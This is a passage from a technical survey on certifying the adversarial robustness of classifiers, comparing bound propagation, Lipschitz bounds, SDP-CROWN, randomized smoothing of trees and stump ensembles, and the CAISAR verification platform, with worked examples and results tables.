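Semidefinite programming can give much tighter bounds on small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduces one such method, LipSDP, and reports bounds that almost equal the true constant on networks trained on MNIST. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use a semidefinite program to bound the slope only near the test input, and add a test that can confirm the bound is exact. They describe these programs as intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller model that behaves identically near the input.

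### Bound propagation against the product of norms

Chiu and colleagues found that, for l2 perturbations, a method that keeps one number per layer outperformed bound propagation, even though bound propagation uses every weight. Their largest CIFAR-10 network, ConvLarge, has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons.

They first trained a network with the standard loss. Aiming for a Lipschitz constant of 1, they then trained a new network from scratch to reproduce the first one's outputs, with a penalty on the new network's spectral norms. The final network classified 74 per cent of images correctly.

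The researchers tested the first 200 test images at an l2 radius of 8/255 on one graphics card. They call certified accuracy "verified accuracy."

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 6.0% | 286 s |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
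| Upper limit, from attacks | 72.5% | – |

β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS all use branch and bound, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, and it gained them at most 3.5 points over α-CROWN. The product of norms proved about eight times as many images robust as the best of them, after a calculation that took just over a second for the whole network.

The training makes the norms small, which favours their product. On an ordinary network, the product would probably have certified almost nothing. But small norms do not make a network fragile, and attacks failed on 72.5 per cent of the images, so loose bounds explain the low scores of the bound-propagation methods.

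The pattern varied with the network. The table gives verified accuracies, in per cent, for five of the nine networks in the study.

| Network | l2 radius | Upper limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 | 36 | 29 | 32.5 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 |
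| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |

On the small fully connected network, β-CROWN beat both the product bound and SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite relaxation verified 53 per cent of images on that network, one percentage point below the upper limit, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

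On CNN-C, the tighter Lipschitz constant from LipSDP took an hour to compute and raised verified accuracy only from 36.5 to 38.5 per cent. Chiu and colleagues conclude that a global Lipschitz constant alone can be too conservative, even for networks trained to have a small one.

### How a box loses a factor of √n

Bound propagation does poorly here because it replaces a ball with a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance ρ√n from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55. An l2 ball of radius 8/255 allows one colour value to change by eight steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each, while the box allows all of them to change by eight steps at once.

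CROWN minimises its final linear formula over the true ball. The bound loses precision in the hidden layers, where each unit's triangle depends only on the range of that unit's own sum, and these ranges together form a box.

The two-unit network shows the effect. For inputs within l2 distance r of the origin, the sums y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 fill a disc of radius √2·r. Since ReLU(y) = y/2 + |y|/2, each unit's output exceeds the line y/2 by |y|/2. CROWN allows each unit the largest excess it could have alone, 0.71r, which adds up to 1.41r. This gives

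f ≥ 2.5 − x1 − 1.41r ≥ 2.5 − 2.41r,

and a certified radius of 1.04. On the disc, however, y1 and y2 cannot both be large. The sum |y1| + |y2| is at most 2r, so the combined excess is at most r. Using r in place of 1.41r gives f ≥ 2.5 − 2r and the exact radius, 1.25.

With n such units and a ball of radius ρ, the combined excess can reach nρ/2 over the box but only √n·ρ/2 over the ball, so the box overstates it by a factor of √n.

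### One multiplier per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that CROWN computes and replaces the constant term with one that is valid on a ball. Suppose that, at some layer, the verifier needs a lower bound on Σ cᵢReLU(yᵢ), where the vector y lies within distance ρ of a centre m. CROWN supplies a slope gᵢ for each unit. What remains is to find a number h with

Σ cᵢReLU(yᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢyᵢ + h

everywhere on the ball. For any λ above zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that one can use

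h = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖m‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ, gᵢ + λmᵢ, 0).

The formula was derived from a semidefinite program, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The best h is the minimum over the ball of Σ (cᵢReLU(yᵢ) − gᵢyᵢ). Adding the term (λ/2)(‖y − m‖² − ρ²), which is zero or negative inside the ball, cannot raise the sum there, so the minimum of the new expression over all y is a valid h. The squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the new expression splits into a separate problem for each unit. Each problem has a simple solution, and adding up the solutions gives the formula.

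The multiplier λ penalises every unit's distance from the centre at the same rate. The units share one limit on distance, so when one moves far, the others can move less. Giving each unit a separate range loses this dependence.

In the two-unit network, m is zero, ρ is √2·r, both cᵢ are −1 and both gᵢ are −½. The best multiplier is λ = 1/(2r), which gives h = −r, the exact value found above. Doubling λ loosens the bound to h = −1.25r, which is still better than CROWN's −1.41r. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient ascent along with the slopes α. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² variables for a layer of n units, while SDP-CROWN adds only one.

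### Where SDP-CROWN remains loose

The improvement is at most a factor of √n, and the proof covers only one layer of ReLUs with a ball centred at zero. For deeper networks the evidence is experimental.

The method also needs a ball around the sums at every hidden layer, whose radius it computes by multiplying spectral norms, so part of the looseness of the product remains. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a layer with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), which turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse. The ellipse extends 1.62 from its centre in one direction and only 0.62 in the other, but the enclosing ball extends 1.62 in every direction. They extend the theorem to ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinate axes, which fit such sets better. In the chain of copying blocks, the radii of the balls would double with each block.

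In the experiments, SDP-CROWN ran on top of α-CROWN without splitting units. On ConvLarge, nine per cent of the images were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. Chiu and colleagues note that every convex relaxation must become loose once the radius is large enough.

SDP-CROWN is also designed for l2 perturbations. Under the l∞ norm, the perturbation set is already a box, and enclosing it in an l2 ball would loosen it, because the ball's radius must be at least √n times the box's half-width.

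Purpose-built Lipschitz networks still do better on CIFAR-10. The strongest ones described earlier certified more than 70 per cent of test images at 36/255, a radius over four times larger, with one forward pass per image. SDP-CROWN is more useful when a developer can retrain a conventional network with small norms but does not want to replace its layers.

### Why trees have no Lipschitz constant

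For any classifier, the predicted class jumps at a decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz certificate works because it applies to the scores that determine the class, which change gradually in a network. A tree's scores also jump, so this reasoning does not apply to trees.

The tree T1 from earlier returns 2 if x1 ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. For any t > 0, the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 + t get outputs that differ by 3, so the output changes by 3/t per unit of distance. This is 300 for t = 0.01 and 3 million for t = 0.000001. No finite Lipschitz constant covers every t, and dividing the margin by ever larger constants gives a radius that approaches zero.

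The slope inside a leaf is no more useful, because it is zero however close the input is to the threshold. At x1 = 0 the robust distance is 0.5 and at x1 = 0.499 it is 0.001, but the output is 2 and the slope is 0 at both. A program that estimated the Lipschitz constant from slopes would get zero and wrongly certify an infinite radius.

Restricting the Lipschitz constant to the perturbation set does not make the method useful for trees. The constant is 0 if the tree's output is the same on the whole set, and infinite otherwise. To find out which, the verifier has to compare the set with the tree's thresholds, as a tree verifier does anyway. The bound also fails to certify some robust ensembles. For example, the sum of T1 and T2 stays positive on the set |x1| ≤ 1, so the ensemble is robust, but the sum jumps between 4 and 1, so its constant there is infinite.

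### A continuous score with the same classes

One can give a tree a different score that does have a Lipschitz constant. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) needed such a score in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* for an algorithm that searches for changes to an input that would reverse a model's decision. The algorithm could run forever on a function with jumps.

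A two-class decision tree can be given a score that equals the decision threshold on every leaf of one class. On the leaves of the other class, the score is the threshold minus the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its leaf. If each test in the tree uses a single coordinate, this score has Lipschitz constant 1. It gives the same classes as the tree except on some leaf edges.

The score is a weak robustness certificate. Consider the earlier tree that tests x1 ≤ 3, then x2 ≤ 6.5 on the left or x2 ≤ 5 on the right, and returns B if the second test fails. The input (3.5, 8) belongs to class B and lies 0.5 from the edge at x1 = 3, so the certified radius is 0.5. But the leaf across that edge is also B, and the nearest input of class A is at l∞ distance 1.5. Inputs of class A get no certificate at all because their score is exactly at the threshold. To certify them, the verifier would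 need a second function with the classes swapped.

The ideal score would be the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues observe that this distance is the largest possible certificate and has slope 1 almost everywhere. For a single tree, the leaf comparison in the earlier section computes it exactly. For an ensemble, computing it is as hard as complete verification. Both computations require examining the leaves, and knowing the Lipschitz constant doesn't reduce that work.

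### Soft splits

Another option is to replace the ordinary (hard) tree with a soft one. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) replaces each test with a logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Every input then reaches every leaf with some weight, and the tree returns the weighted sum of the leaf values. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) traces the idea to work by Jordan and Jacobs in 1994. Both papers use soft trees because gradient descent can train them.

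Soft trees also have a finite Lipschitz constant. A soft version of T1 is

2 − 3s((x1 − 0.5)/w), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and w sets the width of the transition. The steepest slope of s is 1/4, so the constant is 3/(4w). The table gives the resulting certificates at x1 = 0, where the hard tree's robust distance is 0.5.

| Width w | Score at 0 | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius | Boundary of the soft tree |
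|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 0.26 | 0.569 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 75 | 0.027 | 0.507 |

With a wide transition, the certificate is almost exact for the soft tree, but its radius of 0.80 would be false for the hard tree, which changes class just above 0.5. As w decreases, the soft tree approaches the hard one and the certified radius shrinks towards zero.

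If each test uses one coordinate, a soft tree of depth D whose leaf values span a range R has a Lipschitz constant of at most DR/(4w), so the bound grows with depth. For an ensemble, the quick bound adds up the constants of the trees, as if all of them were steepest at the same place and in the same direction. Training could keep these constants small, as it does for Lipschitz networks, but the trees could then not separate inputs as sharply.

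Hard trees are easy to verify because their output is constant on boxes. Soft trees lack this property, so comparing leaves does not give an exact answer, even for a single tree. A complete search would have to bound the logistic functions piece by piece, as verifiers do for networks with sigmoid units.

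## Smoothing applied to the other three kinds of model

Of the four methods, smoothing comes closest to a single algorithm for every kind of model. It needs only the base classifier's outputs, so the same program works on a tree ensemble, a ReLU network or a Lipschitz network. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be far less robust.

### One program for any base classifier

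Smoothing can certify more inputs on ReLU networks than methods designed for those networks. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Li and colleagues trained base networks on inputs chosen to mislead the smoothed classifier. Their best CIFAR-10 model certified 68.2 per cent of images at an l∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 53.9 and 50.0 per cent for two earlier methods that trained single networks to suit deterministic bounds. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing because the researchers picked the best of many models, some of which had extra training data.

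The two guarantees can differ widely. Suppose a one-dimensional tree returns A if x ≤ 1 and B otherwise, except for an extra leaf that returns B for 0.10 < x ≤ 0.11. At x = 0, the tree's robust distance is 0.10. If the tree is smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the noise goes above 1 with probability 0.023 and lands in the extra leaf with probability 0.008, so the probability of A is p = 0.969. The smoothed tree's certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.94, over nine times the original tree's robust distance.

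Both figures are correct. At x = 0.105 the tree returns B, but the smoothed tree returns A, because 95 per cent of the noisy copies of 0.105 fall in leaves of class A.

### Deploying the smoothed model

Deploying the smoothed classifier itself is one way to keep the larger radius. The guarantee then covers the deployed model, apart from sampling error, but every prediction requires many runs of the base classifier. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 runs per prediction by default, although far fewer are often enough.

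Smoothing also changes the tree's predictions. If a leaf of class B lies between leaves of class A, the smoothed tree returns B at the leaf's centre only if the leaf is wider than 1.35σ. For σ = 0.5 that is 0.67, so smoothing removes the leaf between 0.10 and 0.11. The minimum width grows with the number of coordinates. A box bounded on both sides in ten coordinates must be 3.7σ wide in each, because a noisy copy has to stay inside all ten intervals. Removing a narrow leaf improves the classifier if the leaf was a mistake, but loses a real pattern in the data if the leaf captured one.

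Smoothing also makes a tree's answer harder to explain. A person can follow the tests that led a single tree to its answer, and *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) gives this as a reason people use tree-based models in medicine and finance. A smoothed tree's answer is a vote over thousands of noisy inputs, which may follow different paths through the tree.

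### Why finding one bad point is not enough

ReLU and tree verifiers search for a single input that changes the class, but certifying a smoothed classifier requires the total probability of all such inputs under the noise. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so the search would find a counterexample for almost every base classifier, without showing whether the total probability is 0.0001 or 0.9.

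The two-unit network used earlier shows the extra work. Its margin is

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the noise is uniform and moves each coordinate by up to λ = 2. At the origin, the noisy inputs fill a square of area 16. A verifier that searched this square could stop on reaching (2, 0), where f = −1.5. But to find p, we have to measure the area where f is negative in every linear piece.

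| First unit | Second unit | f is negative where | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > 1.25 | 2.4375 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 2.5 | 0.5625 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 > 2.5 | 0.5625 |
| off | off | nowhere | 0 |

The areas add up to 3.5625, so B has probability 0.223 and A has probability 0.777. The formula for uniform noise, 2λ(p − ½), gives the smoothed network a certified l1 radius of 1.11, with no sampling error.

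*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) proposes a general form of this calculation. Weighted model integration splits the input space into regions described by linear constraints, integrates a probability density over each region, and adds up the results. The framework describes trees, random forests and ReLU networks with nested "if" conditions like those an SMT solver accepts. It is therefore a unified verifier in the sense that it uses one encoding for these models, this time to compute probabilities.

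Exact solvers for weighted model integration mostly require densities made of polynomial pieces. Uniform noise has such a density, but Gaussian noise generally has to be approximated or randomly sampled. Size is a greater problem, because the number of regions to integrate over can grow exponentially, and computing the volume of even one is hard in high dimension. The main worked example is a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of eight units, and Morettin and colleagues call scaling beyond very simple models an open challenge.

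An existing verifier can also be part of a larger algorithm. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that counts the inputs in a box that violate a property. It calls a complete verifier twice on each box, once to check for unsafe inputs and once to check for safe ones. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process. On a two-input network and a grid with spacing 0.01, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7 per cent, were unsafe.

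This algorithm could be adapted to smoothing by weighting each box by the probability that the noise lands in it. The total weight of the boxes known to contain only class A would be a valid lower bound on p, even if the verifier stopped early. But the number of boxes needed to cover a sloping boundary closely grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Marzari and colleagues report that their exact count can't handle even moderately large networks. Their faster alternative, CountingProVe, is randomized and returns a bound that holds with a stated probability, so the certificate would again be probabilistic.

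Smoothing can also reuse the same noise values for every prediction. The test x + η ≤ θ is the same as x ≤ θ − η, so smoothing one tree with 1,000 fixed noise values gives a vote among 1,000 shifted copies of the tree. A tree verifier can accept this model, but it must verify an ensemble instead of a single tree. For a ReLU network, the verifier would have to handle 1,000 copies of the network at once.

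### How hard it is to compute the probability

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count is above zero exactly when one does. Their proof uses an earlier construction that turns a formula into a network with exactly one unsafe input for each satisfying assignment, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the assignments.

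The theorem does not apply directly to Gaussian noise, because it assumes a finite grid of inputs and weights every point equally. For example, the margin of the 3-SAT network from the ReLU section reaches zero at one isolated point for each satisfying assignment, but Gaussian noise has probability zero of hitting any of these points, however many there are.

The hardness does carry over if each assignment corresponds to a region instead of a point. Suppose the test input is at the origin and a variable is true when its coordinate is positive. With v variables, the signs of the coordinates divide the space into 2ᵛ regions, one for each assignment, and each has probability 2⁻ᵛ under the noise. The tree ensemble from the earlier 3-SAT construction, with its thresholds moved to zero, has a negative score exactly where every clause holds, so the probability of a negative score is the number of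 satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵛ. Computing this probability exactly for a tree ensemble is therefore #P-hard.

For a ReLU network, we can replace each jump with a ramp so narrow that the noise almost never lands on it. The error in the probability is then less than half of 2⁻ᵛ, and rounding gives the correct count.

This result applies to exact computation in the worst case. With 60 variables, one assignment changes the probability by about 10⁻¹⁸, which has no practical effect on a certified radius near p = 0.9. Sampling avoids the difficulty by allowing a small error. About 38,000 samples estimate p to within 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, whatever the number of inputs, trees or units. A deterministic certificate cannot rely on sampling, so it needs a base classifier with a simpler structure.

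### Decision stumps without sampling

Decision stumps have such a structure, because each tests only one coordinate. Horváth and colleagues use this in their method, DRS, to compute p for an ensemble of stumps without sampling. DRS works with any noise that is independent across coordinates and has a distribution function that is easy to compute.

DRS first groups the stumps by coordinate, as the exact l∞ verifier for stumps does. Because the noise is independent across coordinates, the outputs of the groups are independent too. DRS then uses dynamic programming, adding one group at a time to a table of possible totals and their probabilities.

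In the three-stump example from the tree section, the margin of 7 falls by 5 if x1 reaches 0.6, and by 4 for each of x2 and x3 that reaches 0.5. With σ = 0.5, x1 reaches its threshold with probability 0.115, and x2 and x3 each reach theirs with probability 0.159.

| Total fall in the margin | After x1 | After x2 | After x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.745 | 0.626 |
| 4 | – | 0.140 | 0.236 |
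| 5 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.081 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.022 |
| 9 | – | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 13 | – | – | 0.003 |

For example, the 0.236 in the last column is the total probability of two ways to get a fall of 4 points. Either x2 reaches its threshold and x3 does not, or only x3 reaches its threshold. The class changes if the fall exceeds 7 points, which has probability 0.056, so p is 0.944 and the smoothed ensemble has an l2 radius of 0.795. The original ensemble has a counterexample at (0, 0.5, 0.5), only 0.707 away.

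With arbitrary leaf values, the number of possible totals can double with every stump. DRS therefore rounds each leaf value to one of about 100 evenly spaced levels, so that many totals coincide and the table stays small. Some such restriction is necessary, because with arbitrary values the calculation includes counting the solutions to a knapsack problem, which is #P-complete. The developer rounds the values when building the smoothed model, so the certificate is exact for the rounded model. On a task that separates the digits 1 and 5, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 was 86.2 per cent with either 100 or 10,000 levels. With only three or five levels, the classifier gave every image the same class.

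For the digits 2 and 6, DRS certified about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps in 1.2 seconds using single-precision arithmetic and 3 seconds using double precision. The certificates are deterministic apart from rounding errors, and they avoid the limit that sampling places on the radius. On the digits 1 and 5, the average certified radius was 33 per cent larger than with 100,000 samples per image.

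The table compares DRS with the incomplete verifier from *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*. The DRS results are for stumps trained separately, without boosting.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy, earlier method | Certified, earlier method | Clean accuracy, DRS | Certified, DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | l2, 0.7 | 91.2% | 60.6% | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | l2, 0.4 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
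| MNIST, 1 or 5 | l2, 0.8 | 95.6% | 63.4% | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | l2, 0.8 | 86.3% | 23.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | l1, 1.0 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 93.9% |

The gains are large, but the earlier method certifies the stump ensemble itself, while DRS certifies a smoothed version of a differently trained ensemble. The results therefore do not show that DRS is a better verifier for an existing ensemble.

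Some of the stumps trained for DRS are useless without the noise. Suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1, the noise is uniform between −2 and 2, and a stump tests whether the noisy pixel is above 2. A pixel of 1 passes with probability one quarter, and a pixel of 0 never passes. Without noise, neither passes, so the stump gives the same output for every image. Horváth and colleagues found many thresholds outside the range of the data when they trained with large uniform noise. An ensemble of only such stumps would put every clean image in the same class, but its smoothed version could still classify images correctly.

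Tables of personal or financial data are also difficult to smooth, because Gaussian noise can't sensibly be added to a category such as occupation. DRS leaves categories unsmoothed and calculates the most damage an attacker could do by changing a given number of them. In a test predicting whether a person's income was above $50,000, DRS certified 73.9 per cent of people, averaged over the two classes, at an l2 radius of 0.25 for the numerical inputs. When the attacker could also change one category, the figure fell to 61.7 per cent.

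### Why deeper trees break the method

A single tree of any depth is still easy to smooth exactly. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities that each coordinate falls in that leaf's interval. The earlier tree tests x1 ≤ 3, then x2 ≤ 6.5 on the left or x2 ≤ 5 on the right. With input (1, 4) and σ = 1, its two B leaves have probabilities 0.0061 and 0.0036, so p is 0.990 and the l2 radius is 2.34. The unsmoothed tree's robust distance is 2.24.

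An ensemble of deep trees is harder because its trees usually share coordinates. Suppose two trees both have a bad leaf where x1 > 0.5, and noise reaches that region with probability 0.159. Both trees then fail together with the same probability. A program that treated them as independent would compute 0.025 and could certify too large a radius.

For stumps, grouping by coordinate solves this. For deeper trees, grouping works only if the groups stay small. If one tree tests x1 and x2, another tests x2 and x3, and a third tests x3 and x4, all three belong in one group. The program must then consider every combination of leaves that an input can reach, and the number of combinations can multiply with each added tree. The depth-three trees in the 3-SAT construction share coordinates in this way, so no grouping method can be efficient for all tree ensembles unless #P problems can be solved efficiently.

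Horváth and colleagues extend DRS to ensembles whose trees share no coordinates. They think this restriction matters little in practice because earlier work found deep ensembles much less robust than stumps under these norms. But that work used an incomplete verifier, so loose bounds may explain part of the difference.

### A smoothed classifier is a Lipschitz function

Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates rest on the same argument. Salman and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the score Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1 in the l2 norm. Their proof works for any base classifier if p is strictly between 0 and 1. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states that the Lipschitz constant is 1/σ for any other σ.

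1. Let η be the noise and u a direction of length 1. Moving the input a small distance t along u multiplies the probability density at x + η by about 1 + t(u·η)/σ². The slope of p along u is therefore the average of (u·η)/σ² over the noise, with zero in place of this value wherever the base classifier does not return A.
2. For a given p, the extreme case is again a half-space. The slope is greatest if A occupies the noise with the highest values of u·η. For this half-space, the slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.
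3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying this by the slope of p cancels φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) along u is at most 1/σ.

The score Φ⁻¹(p) is positive when p is above one half. Dividing it by its Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, gives σΦ⁻¹(p), the same radius that Cohen and colleagues derived by comparing two noise distributions. With several classes, the top class's score can fall and the second class's score can rise, each by up to 1/σ per unit of distance. Multiplying the gap between the two scores by σ/2 therefore gives a sharper radius that uses both probabilities.

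Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of p itself, by about 0.8/σ. For the tree with the extra leaf, that bound certifies a radius of only 0.29, compared with 0.94 from Φ⁻¹(p). The radius is smaller because the bound is the same everywhere, even though p can change only slowly when it is near 1.

The Lipschitz form also applies to classifiers that can abstain. The classifier in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) abstains unless p is above some level p₀. It gives the same answer, without abstaining, within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)). For the same tree and p₀ = 0.9, this distance is about 0.30. The result applies to any smoothed score between 0 and 1, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses it for networks that output features instead of classes.

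A Lipschitz network computes its scores in one forward pass, and the bound on how fast they can change comes from its weights. For a smoothed classifier, the noise fixes this bound at 1/σ whatever the weights are, but the verifier usually has to estimate the score from samples.

Smoothing a Lipschitz network replaces a score that is quick to compute with one that is slow to estimate. If the network's margin has Lipschitz constant 1, then by a standard result about Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier's radius is at least the median margin over the noisy copies. The ordinary certificate uses the margin on the clean input. Smoothing can increase the radius if the network keeps large margins under noise, but a network trained only on clean images may not keep them.

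Smoothing gives trees a Lipschitz constant, which ordinary trees lack. The soft splits described earlier are an example, because averaging a hard threshold over logistic noise gives exactly the logistic function they use. With DRS, a smoothed stump ensemble has a known constant and a score that the verifier can compute without sampling, so its certificate is deterministic, like that of a Lipschitz network.

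## Platforms that put several verifiers behind one interface

A program can inspect a model file, identify the type of classifier it contains and call a suitable verifier, so the user has to learn one tool instead of four. Such a program unifies only the interface, because the proofs still come from separate methods.

### What a model file leaves out

Some models are easy to match to a verifier. A file of thresholds and leaf values goes to a tree verifier, and a file of matrices and ReLUs can go to a branch-and-bound verifier.

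Lipschitz networks are harder to recognise because they can use the same operations as ordinary networks. The program could multiply the layer norms, try the one-pass certificate and use branch and bound if the certified radius is too small. But the product can be larger than a bound the designers proved another way, as it is for some residual layers, so the user may have to supply the designers' bound.

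The file for a smoothed classifier may contain only the base classifier. Smoothing can change the radius a lot, as it did for the tree with a narrow extra leaf in the previous section, so the program has to prompt the owner to specify whether they will smooth the classifier and with what noise.

### How CAISAR handles networks

CEA-List's CAISAR platform is built on Why3, a system for proving ordinary programs correct. Users write specifications in Why3's language, WhyML. To specify local robustness under the l∞ norm, they require the model to give the same answer on every vector whose coordinates are all within ε of the test input's. CAISAR adds commands to load a model, read a dataset and apply the model to a vector, so one short specification can cover every row of a dataset.

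CAISAR converts each network into a graph whose nodes are operations such as additions and matrix products. Each node also records the shape of its inputs and outputs and the type of number it uses. Alberti and colleagues use this graph to move parts of a specification into the model. Suppose f and g are networks, and the user wants to prove that

g(f(x1), x1 + ε) + f(x0) > 0

for all x0, x1 and ε within given bounds. Most network verifiers accept only one network at a time and no calculations on its inputs. CAISAR therefore builds a larger network h out of two copies of f, one copy of g and the additions. It then asks an existing verifier to prove that h(x0, x1, ε) > 0.

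The nine back ends do different jobs:

| Back end | Use |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum | Verifying neural networks |
| SAVer | Verifying support vector machines |
| cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | Solving general SMT problems |
| AIMOS | Testing a model on transformed inputs |

AIMOS runs tests and does not produce proofs. In one test, it mirrored the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks and checked whether the advice was mirrored too. The advice was mirrored in 89.7 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the aircraft's previous instruction.

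Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues wanted CAISAR to choose a suitable tool itself when they first described the platform in *CAISAR* (2022). Users of the current version still name the verifier in the command, according to CEA LIST's guide, *CAISAR*. Alberti and colleagues are developing heuristics that would suggest a verifier based on past successes with similar models and properties.

To add a solver, a developer writes a driver file that lists the theories the solver supports and specifies how to read its output. The developer also supplies a command-line template and, if necessary, code that translates specifications into the solver's format.

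CAISAR 5.0, the latest version listed in the project's release notes (2025), is dated 19 December 2025. It added properties that cover a whole input domain and a single setting that trades precision for speed in every supported verifier.

### The separate route for boosted trees

CEA (2022) added boosted trees from the XGBoost library through a separate command marked "experimental". The program turns each tree into nested conditions over real numbers, such as "if x1 < 3 then 2, else −1", and adds up their outputs. An SMT solver could accept this encoding, but the first version of the command printed the logical problem without calling a solver. It also fixed the inputs at the values in the first row of a dataset, so there was no perturbation set to check.

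The source code for version 5.0 of CEA's *package caisar* (2025) still gives trees their own data type, separate from the graph for networks. The code handles regression and two-class models, but not XGBoost's linear models or DART, a variant that drops random trees during training. It always sends a missing value to the left branch, and the developers left a comment to check whether such a value can also go right. If some model can send it right, the logical problem would describe a different function from the one that model computes.

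Alberti and colleagues list boosted trees among the models CAISAR supports, but the guide to version 5.0 mentions only neural networks and support vector machines. Because CAISAR handles trees by a separate route, it cannot merge a network and a tree into one graph, as it can with two networks. An SMT solver could still handle both together, since CAISAR can translate a network into the solver's input language.

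### The price of generality

CAISAR's treatment of support vector machines shows how much worse a general method can perform than a specialized one. A support vector machine compares an input with stored training examples and adds up the weighted results. The sign of the total decides between two classes. With ten classes, the classifier repeats this for all 45 pairs and picks the class that wins most often.

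CAISAR's graph can represent all of this, so a neural-network verifier can check it. Alberti and colleagues ran ten robustness queries on a digit classifier, once with SAVer and once with PyRAT called through CAISAR. Both tools gave the same results, with eight inputs robust and two not.

| | SAVer | PyRAT through CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest query | 35 ms | 18.6 s |
| Slowest query | 53 ms | 22.0 s |
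| Average | 45 ms | 20.2 s |

On average, the general route took about 450 times as long. Alberti and colleagues do not break down the time. The ten PyRAT times are close together regardless of the answer, which suggests that fixed overhead, such as loading and converting the model, accounts for much of the total. If so, the ratio would be smaller on harder queries.

SAVer can check only robustness properties. It cannot check, for example, that two classifiers always give similar scores, or that a network followed by a support vector machine behaves correctly. Alberti and colleagues add that SAVer no longer seems to be actively developed.

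Moving parts of a specification into the graph can also slow verification. The ACAS Xu networks expect rescaled inputs, so Alberti and colleagues wrote ten properties in the original units and let CAISAR add the rescaling to the network. PyRAT settled six of the ten properties in their usual form but only two in the new form, timing out on the rest. nnenum crashed on three of the properties in the new form because of a known bug in how it reads network files, but took at most 9 seconds on each of the others. Alberti and colleagues attribute the overhead to the many small nodes that CAISAR inserts, since network verifiers work best on large arrays.

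CAISAR can also express properties that its back ends cannot yet prove or disprove. Alberti and colleagues tried to verify one network feeding another. PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour, and a third tool reported that the property failed. When they compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier timed out.

### What each method takes in and returns

A common interface has to handle more than different file formats, because the four methods verify somewhat different properties. The table uses the main version of each method.

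| | Trees | ReLU networks | Lipschitz networks | Smoothed classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Thresholds and leaf values | Weights | Scores at the input and a bound on the Lipschitz constant | Base classifier's outputs under known noise |
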